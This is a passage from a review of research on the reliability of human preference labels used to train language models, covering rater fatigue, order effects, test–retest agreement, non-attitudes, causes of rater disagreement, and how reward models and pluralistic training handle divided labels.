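where t is the number of hours since the worker's last break of at least ten minutes. The fitted curve is U-shaped. According to the published coefficients, the odds of a minority answer fall by almost 40% over the first 1.6 hours, return to their starting level after about 3.2 hours, and are 1.9 times that level after four. But half of the sessions lasted 41 minutes or less, so in a typical session people stopped while their agreement with the majority was still improving. Mortágua's simulated annotators began to tire after 50 labels, which these workers would reach in 45 seconds.

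Time at work also added little to the model's predictions. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks answers by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Adding working time raised it by 0.009. Adding the worker effect as well raised it by another 0.072, and adding the image effect instead of the worker effect raised it by 0.138.

In a second dataset, with 18 workers over two days, long stretches of work showed no effect on the odds of a minority answer once the model allowed for differences between workers. Without that adjustment, long stretches appeared to raise the odds, probably because the people who worked longest without a break disagreed more often regardless of how long they had been working.

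Liao and colleagues treat the worker effect as relative skill, but it could also reflect a habit of declining to decide. In the second dataset, "can't solve" made up 4.6% of all answers, and the average rate of minority answers was 5.2%. Most of those minority answers were "can't solve", so the model would score a cautious worker and an incompetent one alike.

Accuracy is a better measure where items have correct answers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined the records of 2,571 crowd workers who each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. If every worker had the average accuracy of 95%, chance would produce only one or two such drops. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so harder images did not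 cause the drops.

Nine of the eighteen had passed the attention checks. One of them, who passed nine checks out of ten, fell to about 15% accuracy around the hundredth image and then recovered completely. Attention checks can therefore miss a serious lapse, but such lapses affected fewer than 1% of workers in this short, easy task. Results may differ for longer and harder work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

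### What the rater saw just before

Judgements can shift within a session even if the rater is wide awake. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers rated the emotion in about 2,600 clips of people talking about their lives. Some workers heard the clips in random order, and others heard each monologue in sequence. The two groups' average ratings differed slightly. The random-order group agreed with one another more, but the sequence group came closer to the speakers' own reports of how they felt. Hearing the clips in sequence gave workers more information about the speaker, so the differences were not purely due to contrast between neighbouring clips.

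One rater described a contrast effect to Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. The task was to score texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). The rater thought that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text too low. The researchers also heard that working from home might have produced slightly different scores from working in a laboratory. Both reports are recollections and were not measured, but a similar contrast effect could plausibly occur with model replies, where a fairly warm reply may look cold after three effusive ones.

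Repetition can also make a rater more sensitive. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. One reported growing more alert to some uses over time. That rater marked 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later. The other rater's figure fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The first rater's increase could have come from irritation with the task or from getting better at noticing bad prose, and the percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

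### Conditions of work

If records of behaviour cannot identify strain, the alternative is to ask the workers. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them.

More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for that time. More than half had at least one other job. These conditions could easily produce rushed or tired labels. Respondents also reported a lack of capacity that rest would not fix, with 87% saying they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

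The organisers recruited through the union, social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be over-represented. The headline figures also combine search raters, writers, evaluators of language models and content moderators, whose jobs involve different kinds of strain. Moderators may spend hours looking at violence and hate speech. Raters who test a model's safety may have to read or write disturbing prompts, often alone and without the support some employers offer. Someone who compares two drafts of a business email faces deadlines and boredom but sees little disturbing material.

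There is therefore still little direct evidence on strain from ordinary preference ranking. The survey also did not link respondents' answers to the labels they produced, so the share of labels given under strain cannot be determined from its percentages. The formal argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) requires that share.

### Telling fatigue from other kinds of drift

A change in a rater's labels over time has at least six possible causes, and each calls for a different control.

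| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Later items are harder | Give each rater the items in a separate random order, or check how other people did on the same items |
| The instructions changed | Store the version with each label, and introduce changes on different dates for different raters |
| Different people work later | Compare each rater with their own earlier work |
| The rater has learned | Hide items with known answers throughout, and count total experience separately from time since a break |
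| Preceding items affect the judgement | Randomise the order and record what came before |
| The rater is tired | Assign breaks and shift lengths at random, and look for recovery after rest |

Several studies used one or two of these controls. Mou and colleagues checked other workers' accuracy on the same images, and Liao and colleagues allowed for differences between workers. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave each rater a separate random order, recomputed their results for each batch, and hid repeated items among the new ones.

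The same three raters worked throughout the Setswana study, so a change of personnel can't explain the low agreement on the seventh batch. But batch number, experience and time of year all advanced together. Abdulmumin and colleagues expect that raters would agree much more on the same tweets under better scheduling. The students could test this by relabelling the seventh batch in a quiet week, mixed with tweets from the first. If agreement on the seventh batch stayed low, the tweets would be the more likely cause.

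Rest is the most useful way to distinguish learning from fatigue, since after a night's sleep a rater should keep what they have learned but lose most of the tiredness. Randomly assigned breaks would work for preference labels too. If raters chose the warm reply more often after three hours of work than after one of these breaks, fatigue would be a good explanation.

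## What happens when the same rater judges twice

Suppose two groups of 100 raters choose between the warm and the practical reply to the grieving user. In the first group, half always choose the warm reply and half always choose the practical one. In the second, everyone tosses a coin. Inter-rater agreement is the same in both groups, because two raters picked at random agree about 50% of the time. The difference appears when everyone judges the same replies again a week later. Raters in the first group repeat all their answers, while those in the second repeat about half.

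### How much of the disagreement lasts

This comparison has a general form. Take one item with two options, A and B, and let p_i be the probability that rater i chooses A. A rater repeats an answer by choosing A twice or B twice, which has probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)². Averaged over raters (E means the average), this gives

test–retest agreement = 1 − 2E[p] + 2E[p²]

Two different raters, picked at random, agree with probability

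inter-rater agreement = 1 − 2E[p] + 2(E[p])²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2(E[p²] − (E[p])²), which is 2Var(p), twice the variance of the raters' probabilities. In the divided group, p is 1 for half the raters and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.25 and the gap is 50 percentage points. The coin-tossers all have the same p, so the gap is zero. Over many items, the gap is the average of 2Var(p).

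The formula assumes that each rater's p stays the same, that the two occasions are independent, that raters don't remember their earlier answers, and that nothing sways several raters at once. Memory raises test–retest agreement, which makes raters look more different than they are, while a shared mood raises inter-rater agreement and makes them look more alike than they are. If a rater's probability changes from p to q between the occasions, and the inter-rater comparison also pairs one person's first answer with another's second, the gap between the two agreement rates becomes twice the covariance of p and q, so only differences between raters that last across both occasions contribute to it.

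Researchers could measure rater state by comparing how often raters repeat their answers within one sitting and across days. Suppose raters choose the warm reply 40% of the time when calm and 80% when distressed, and are equally often in each condition. Within one sitting, their condition doesn't change, and they repeat 60% of their answers. On another day, when their condition is independent of the first, they repeat 52%. The eight-point drop in this example comes entirely from rater state. In practice, fading memory would also lower the repeat rate, so the repeats within a sitting would need many other items in between.

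However, the gap can't separate dispositions from capacities. A rater has a p of 1 if they always pick the warm reply, whether they do so out of taste or from experience with bereaved people.

### What repeat studies have found

Researchers seldom ask raters to judge the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation. Two of the 56 varied the time between judgments, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days. In both, raters were less consistent after longer intervals. This could be because they forgot their earlier answers or because their moods or opinions changed.

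Abercrombie and colleagues also had sixteen American crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The researchers chose texts from four tasks on which earlier raters had disagreed. Overall, the workers changed about 26% of their answers, close to the 25.5% that Abercrombie and others had found for hate speech in 2023.

| Task | Options | Same rater, two weeks apart | Different raters | Gap (points) |
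|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |

For offensive language, different raters disagreed on 31.7% of labels, and individual raters disagreed with themselves on 25.6%. About four-fifths of the disagreement would therefore have appeared even if one person had given all the labels. The gap of 6.1 points means a variance of about 0.03, which is what the formula would give if half the raters called a text offensive 67% of the time and the other half 33% of the time.

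With three options, the gap is the sum of the options' variances, so it still measures lasting differences between raters. By this measure, the raters differed most on whether one sentence follows from another, a task that many researchers treat as objective. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected offence and sentiment to be more subjective.

They had also hoped to use the two agreement rates to explain disagreement. Disagreement among raters whose own judgments stayed the same would suggest that a text was subjective, while disagreement among raters whose own judgments changed would suggest that it was ambiguous. To test this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They often disagreed on the sorting (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), and their categories didn't correspond to the agreement rates. The rates can be used to estimate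 how much of the disagreement persists, but they don't show why raters disagree.

The sixteen workers were about equally inconsistent. Their self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 texts each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a repeat study closer to RLHF. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history. The model had seen some of their personal details before writing one answer but not the other. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

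The researchers then used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. This was a sensible precaution, but the samples are too small to show that strong preferences are more stable. Even the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and probably more, since all the judgements came from only ten people. The counting rule was also strict, because changing from a preference to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat it. In the main data 18% of judgements were ties, and at that rate guessing would give about 41% agreement rather than 50%. Still, people failed to repeat about a third of their choices even though they were judging answers to their own questions, and nobody was better placed to know what they wanted. Each person judged different pairs, so the study has no inter-rater figure to compare with the 68%.

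Raters look much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight people scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again with the order reversed. They repeated the exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never moved by more than one point. Different raters agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 for meaning, even though individual raters repeated their scores most often on that scale. The gap might reflect lasting differences in what people count as the same meaning. But a repeat could come as few as 12 items after the original, so raters could have remembered their scores, and any passing mood probably affected both.

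### Answers without an opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many people who change their minds about the same two texts within days had no settled preference to begin with. They say that before deciding how to combine labels, developers should check whether the labels measure preferences at all.

Their argument starts with surveys of public opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same question, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated. He called such answers *non-attitudes*. People with no opinion give an answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Well-informed people also do this on questions they haven't considered before. Adding a "don't know" option changes the results considerably.

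A *constructed preference* is one that people form while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In psychology experiments, some people choose gamble A over gamble B but put a higher price on B. People also choose differently when they read "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". A rater comparing replies to the grieving user might think first about kindness one day and sleep another, and both are legitimate concerns.

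*Measurement non-invariance* means that the same question measures different things in different people. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each may apply their reading consistently, so repeating the items won't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and testing statistically whether groups with similar overall views respond differently to particular items.

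They sort responses into four types, each with its own remedy.

| Type | What happened | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference and answered because the task required it | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
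| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the task or the scale, or did not read the response | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it, and represent disagreement where it exists |

These types are hard to tell apart even with repeats. Suppose that raters repeat 68% of two-way choices. They might lean mildly towards one option on every item and choose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have fixed views on 36% of items and toss a coin on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 is also 0.68. A coin toss reflects no preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a steady 75% leaning is a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. Collecting a third answer would not help separate the two cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. A fourth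 answer would help, because a rater's answers would split two against two on 15% of items in the first case and 24% in the second.

### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same rater scored similar material at least 15 points apart. They report 136 such cases among 683 similar pairs, or 20%. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have thought one answer was better.

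The paper's appendix gives a very different count at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs inconsistent (55%). The paper's statement that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs probably also comes from this larger pool. Because Kirk and colleagues had participants score competing answers at every turn, PRISM contains roughly 60,000 pairs of answers to the same message. If those pairs make up most of the pool, the 55% largely reflects raters scoring good answers above bad ones, as the task asked.

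The strictest filter required the same rater, prompt, response and model, and left 44 cases in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes. For example, one rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which makes three pairs of scores and so may account for three of the 44 cases. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Four were measurement artifacts. In one of these, the model only repeated the user's message, and the rater scored it 1 one time and 47 the other. In the last case, the model agreed with a political statement, and the rater's scores seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

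The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but that share can't be generalized to all preference labels because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are for this reason. They also don't report how many identical repeats raters scored consistently, so the analysis doesn't yield a test–retest rate for PRISM.

The classification also depends heavily on content. If a score for a greeting changed a lot, the researchers called it a non-attitude because they could think of no preference it might express. They put all 18 cases with generic content in that category. The researchers present this pattern as support for their categories, although it largely follows from how they assigned them.

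A rater in PRISM can reasonably give identical replies different scores, because raters scored competing replies together. A plain greeting may look dull beside three livelier ones but excellent beside three failed replies. The strict filter did not require the competing replies or the earlier conversation to match. Later turns also showed two samples from one model, so some of the identical pairs may have appeared on the same screen, where different scores would suggest carelessness rather than a preference that changed over time.

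### Two wordings of one request

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for seven pairs of similar requests. In 240 of 673 observations, or 36%, a rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers expected a difference for four of the seven pairs. In one of these, for example, the first request is about how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second is about how to do the same with teenagers aged 14 to 16. In 106 observations, the rater's score was more than 15 points higher for the request that the researchers considered worse. These 106 are among the 240, although the appendix classes them as consistent.

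By a narrower count, 78 observations (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. In 31 of these, the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points lower. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. In the other 47, the rater's scores for two requests that the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points.

In one example of the second kind, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to surface wording. However, the average score also fell, from about 80 for the first version to 65 for the second, so many raters evidently saw a difference. They may have thought "maximise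 power" sounded more like an engineering goal than "ignoring alarms" did.

A pair about finding weaknesses in software gives better evidence of unstable judgement. The average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, some up and some down. A rater might still have a lasting reason to trust a "security researcher" more than someone "studying penetration testing", and only having raters judge the same wording twice could rule that out.

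The researchers also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of equivalent requests. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only about 13% of participants shifted by 15 points or more on either pair. Those figures are hard to reconcile, and the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Do inconsistent raters underestimate harm?

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistency has a direction. Without repeated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues measured it from the spread of each rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

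inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of equally many of that rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for prompts on one topic, such as privacy, are as scattered as their scores for a random assortment of prompts. Most raters averaged below 1. The half with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

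This ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgements. Li and colleagues wrote the PluriHarms prompts to range from benign to harmful, so a single theme can contain both mild and serious requests. A rater who gives every privacy prompt an 80 gets a ratio of 0, while one who scores a question about public records lower than a request to stalk someone gets a higher ratio. The measure may therefore penalise raters for telling cases apart, which is part of judging harm well.

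A severe rater also has less room to vary near the top of the scale. The researchers' only protection against this is dividing by each rater's own baseline, which works only partly. For example, a lenient rater might score five mild prompts from 10 to 50 and five serious ones from 50 to 90, in steps of 10, while a severe rater scores each prompt 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100. On the serious prompts, the lenient rater has a ratio of 0.38 and the severe rater 0.17, though the two are equally consistent. On the mild prompts, the severe rater has the higher ratio (0.53 against 0.38), so the two effects nearly cancel. In a dataset with more serious themes than mild ones, they wouldn't cancel, and the severe rater would appear more consistent.

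Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, counting scores above 50 as harmful, and compared panels from the full group with panels from each half. Filtering out the inconsistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and filtering out the consistent half changed it on 11. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reverses the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to add the two results together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

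Some of those changes were bound to happen because the consistent half was also the more severe half, and PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline prompts, which a modest rise in scores will push over 50. Panels drawn from random halves of the raters would show how many verdicts change by chance, and splitting the raters by severity would show whether consistency has any effect beyond severity. The paper doesn't claim that the stricter verdicts are more accurate, and the data couldn't show that they are.

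The researchers also could not predict who would be inconsistent. Using data from 97 raters, they tested ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online toxicity and three psychological factors. None had a clear effect. Women had slightly higher ratios, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the published estimates, about half of the variance in the ratio was between themes and only about a tenth was between raters. Whatever the ratio measures seems to depend more on the theme than on the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this is a reason not to screen raters by background, but none of their variables measured how well someone recognises harm.

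### Whether it matters for training

Unsteady labels matter less if they average out across raters, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. Its raters compared chatbot replies that placed advertisements in different ways. The researchers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated the group's preferences from each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. But both halves came from one workforce with the same tastes and working conditions, so a bias common to everyone would not lower these figures.

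Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some inconsistency is systematic, so averaging won't remove it. Their evidence for a permissive bias is weak, for the reasons above, but the results for the reactor requests support this claim quite well. Even with 91 raters, the average differed by 15 points between two wordings the researchers considered equivalent.

The researchers argue against inattention as a simpler explanation for changed answers, because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. The second reason is stronger, since some of the workers who sorted images passed their attention checks despite serious lapses. The researchers also argue that giving each rater a reliability parameter in a model would not be enough, because a missing preference and an effect of wording need different treatment, and a single adjustment for noise would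 treat them the same way.

They concede that it is still unknown how common these problems are in commercial preference data and whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They also accept that human preference labels may matter less as developers turn to other training signals, though they expect safety training and evaluation to keep relying on people.

Collecting repeats is cheap. In the paper's example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each rater then judges 100 items twice. The paper's suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is too low for judging individuals, because with 20 repeats the standard error of a rater's self-agreement is about 10 percentage points. Twenty repeats per rater would barely separate the steadiest worker from the least steady in the study by Abercrombie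 and colleagues, but would be enough to estimate self-agreement for the group as a whole.

### Consistent and wrong

When items have correct answers, low test–retest agreement limits how accurate a rater can be, but high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the assumptions behind the 2Var(p) formula hold, a rater who repeats 68% of two-way choices can be right at most 80% of the time. The rater reaches that limit by choosing the correct option with probability 0.8 on every item. A rater who chooses the wrong option with probability 0.8 on every item also repeats 68% of choices, but is right only 20% of the time. At 100% self-agreement, accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%.

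In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues also call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean comforting will choose the warm reply to the grieving user every time, even when it recommends a dangerous dose of sleeping pills. If that rater looks up the dose between the two judgments and changes the answer, the correction will lower test–retest agreement.

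## Why raters disagree with one another

The warm reply to the grieving user and the practical one differ in length, tone and content, so raters could disagree about them for several reasons. Researchers have looked for these reasons by comparing the labels different people gave the same items.

### Ten causes of divided preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four raters from a pool of 189 compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and recorded whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters from a pool of about 1,000 scored each response in some 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference, which removes the effect of how harshly the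 rater scores overall. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

A pair counts as divided here if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

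The researchers then read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes.

| Class | Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which reasonable reading of the request to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
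| | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | How technical to be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or plead inability | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | Whether answering beats refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
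| Errors | Mistakes and made-up facts | Whether a response is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree about one pair for several reasons, so each column adds up to about 160%. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Some disagreements come from underspecified requests, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", to which one response described the database server and the other imitated its command prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve causes like these, and that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

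The percentages are rough. Even with 100 examples, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Three of the researchers classified 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately on the full set of causes (a kappa of just under 0.6). The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which helps explain why it has so many disputes about refusals.

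A bigger limitation is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the raters. If one response is seven times as long as the other, length is an obvious explanation, but the raters may have disagreed about something else. Some categories that look like taste could also involve capacity, since it takes some skill to notice that a request can be read in a second way.

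The errors category most directly involves rater capacity. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, and one response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who knows number theory would reject that answer, while another might reward its confident explanation. In the votes, their disagreement would look the same as a difference in taste.

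### Split votes in reward models and model judges

Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when raters agree on which is better, and closer together when they are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 unseen pairs. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on pooled scores put the responses 1.57 points apart on average when nobody opposed the majority's choice. The average gap was still 1.34 points when raters had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

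Some of that confidence is justified. A three-to-one vote counts as divided, and a Bradley–Terry model that gives the majority's choice a 75% chance has predicted that vote perfectly. But the gaps did not help identify divided pairs. Using a small gap as the signal gave an area under the ROC curve between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public reward models did no better, and neither did models trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. A small gap is also ambiguous, since it can mean either indifference or an even split.

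The researchers' alternative gives each response a mean score and a variance, and treats the difference between two responses' scores as a draw from a bell curve. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more in either direction counts as a strong preference. For two responses with equal means, the model predicts ties 68% of the time and almost no strong preferences if the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts ties 20% of the time and strong preferences 23% of the time in each direction.

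This model predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary ones and raised the area under the curve to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the full spread of 1–5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but these gains are modest. The variance also describes each response rather than individual raters, so it doesn't show which raters differ or whether they would differ again. Finding that out requires a model with separate terms for individual raters.

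Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested was just as decisive as the reward models. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74% of pairs where raters were divided and 73% of pairs where they agreed, compared with 43% of pairs that most raters called ties. When raters were divided and one response complied with a request while the other refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified requests, its scores averaged 8.5 out of 10 for responses that covered several readings and 6.9 for those that asked what the user meant.

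A developer whose model refuses whenever some raters consider a request unsafe would therefore lose points on such a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing prompts that divide raters from general tests of ability. Removing them would be fairer to cautious models, but it would also exclude prompts on which raters disagree because only some of them can spot an error.

### Training on one group's feedback

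A different approach is to compare groups of people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using five-point scales. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. An uncensored model wrote the responses, so some were offensive.

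The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, as the regression tables in the extended version (2025) show. If half of women's ratings were above some level of toxicity, an odds ratio of 0.82 would put 45% of men's ratings above it, five percentage points fewer. From the same 50% baseline, the 44% increase in odds for emotional awareness would be a difference of nine points. Politics, ethnicity, age and country had no clear effect on toxicity ratings.

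Raters in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group the researchers compared, so a rater's gender, politics or ethnicity is a weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular response.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They scored the results with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table lists the average effects across the seven models, in percentage points.

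| Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 4.9 higher |
| White rather than Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.6 higher |
| Female rather than male raters | Toxicity | 3.5 lower |
| Five-point rather than two-point scale | Toxicity | 4.4 lower |
| All ratings rather than majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 lower |
| All ratings rather than unanimous ones only | Toxicity | 20.3 lower |

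The group effects are statistically significant, so the choice of raters can change a trained model's behaviour, but it is less clear which difference between the groups causes the change. In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the model with the better score. A lasting difference in severity could explain this even if the groups had the same idea of what toxicity is.

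The results also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of the trained models. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but participants from the groups never rated the trained models. A model trained on Black participants' feedback might seem more emotionally aware to Black users and less so to GPT-4o-mini. The samples were fairly small, with 138 Black participants who could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

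### Rating scales and pooled labels

Ali and colleagues describe the effects of technical choices as even stronger than those of rater groups. For the rating scale, the effect looks stronger mostly because of the units. They report that a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a two-point scale did, but the difference is 4.4 percentage points, about the same as the group effects. They also created the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones. The comparison therefore measures the effect of discarding information, and raters who see only two options might behave differently.

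How the researchers handled disagreement had larger effects. Relative to an untrained model, toxicity fell by 24.2 points when they kept all ratings, 22.9 when they averaged them, 15.8 when they used a majority vote, 14.6 when they used one rater's score per response, and 3.9 when they kept only unanimous ratings. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that suppressing it makes models less safe.

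A simpler explanation for the worst result, which came from requiring unanimity, is that too little data was left. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time, so requiring unanimity would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. The amount of data alone can't explain why averaging worked much better than choosing a single rater, since both leave one score per response. But an average of three scores is less noisy than one score even when all the disagreement is random error. The experiment is therefore a good reason to keep all the ratings, but weaker evidence that the disagreements reflect values.

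The training algorithm mattered too. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several of a model's own responses with one another, cut it by 2.0 points.

### Labels that contradict a list of principles

Raters usually have to decide for themselves what "better" or "safer" means. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom *alignment discretion* and compare it with the discretion of judges, who must apply broad legal principles to particular cases.

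To measure it, they took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project that had asked the public for rules for chatbots. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or that neither did. This gives three possible outcomes:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
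- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Raters need discretion in cases of conflict and indifference. In a case of consensus, a rater who picks the other response has departed from the principles, and the researchers call the rate of such departures *discretion arbitrariness*:

arbitrariness = consensus pairs where the label opposes the principles / consensus pairs with a label

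The rate was 28.9% for the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, it was 14.4% for overall preferences, 20.0% for helpfulness labels and 14.0% for safety labels.

When principles conflicted, the researchers estimated which ones the labels tend to match. They gave each principle a weight and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of responses.

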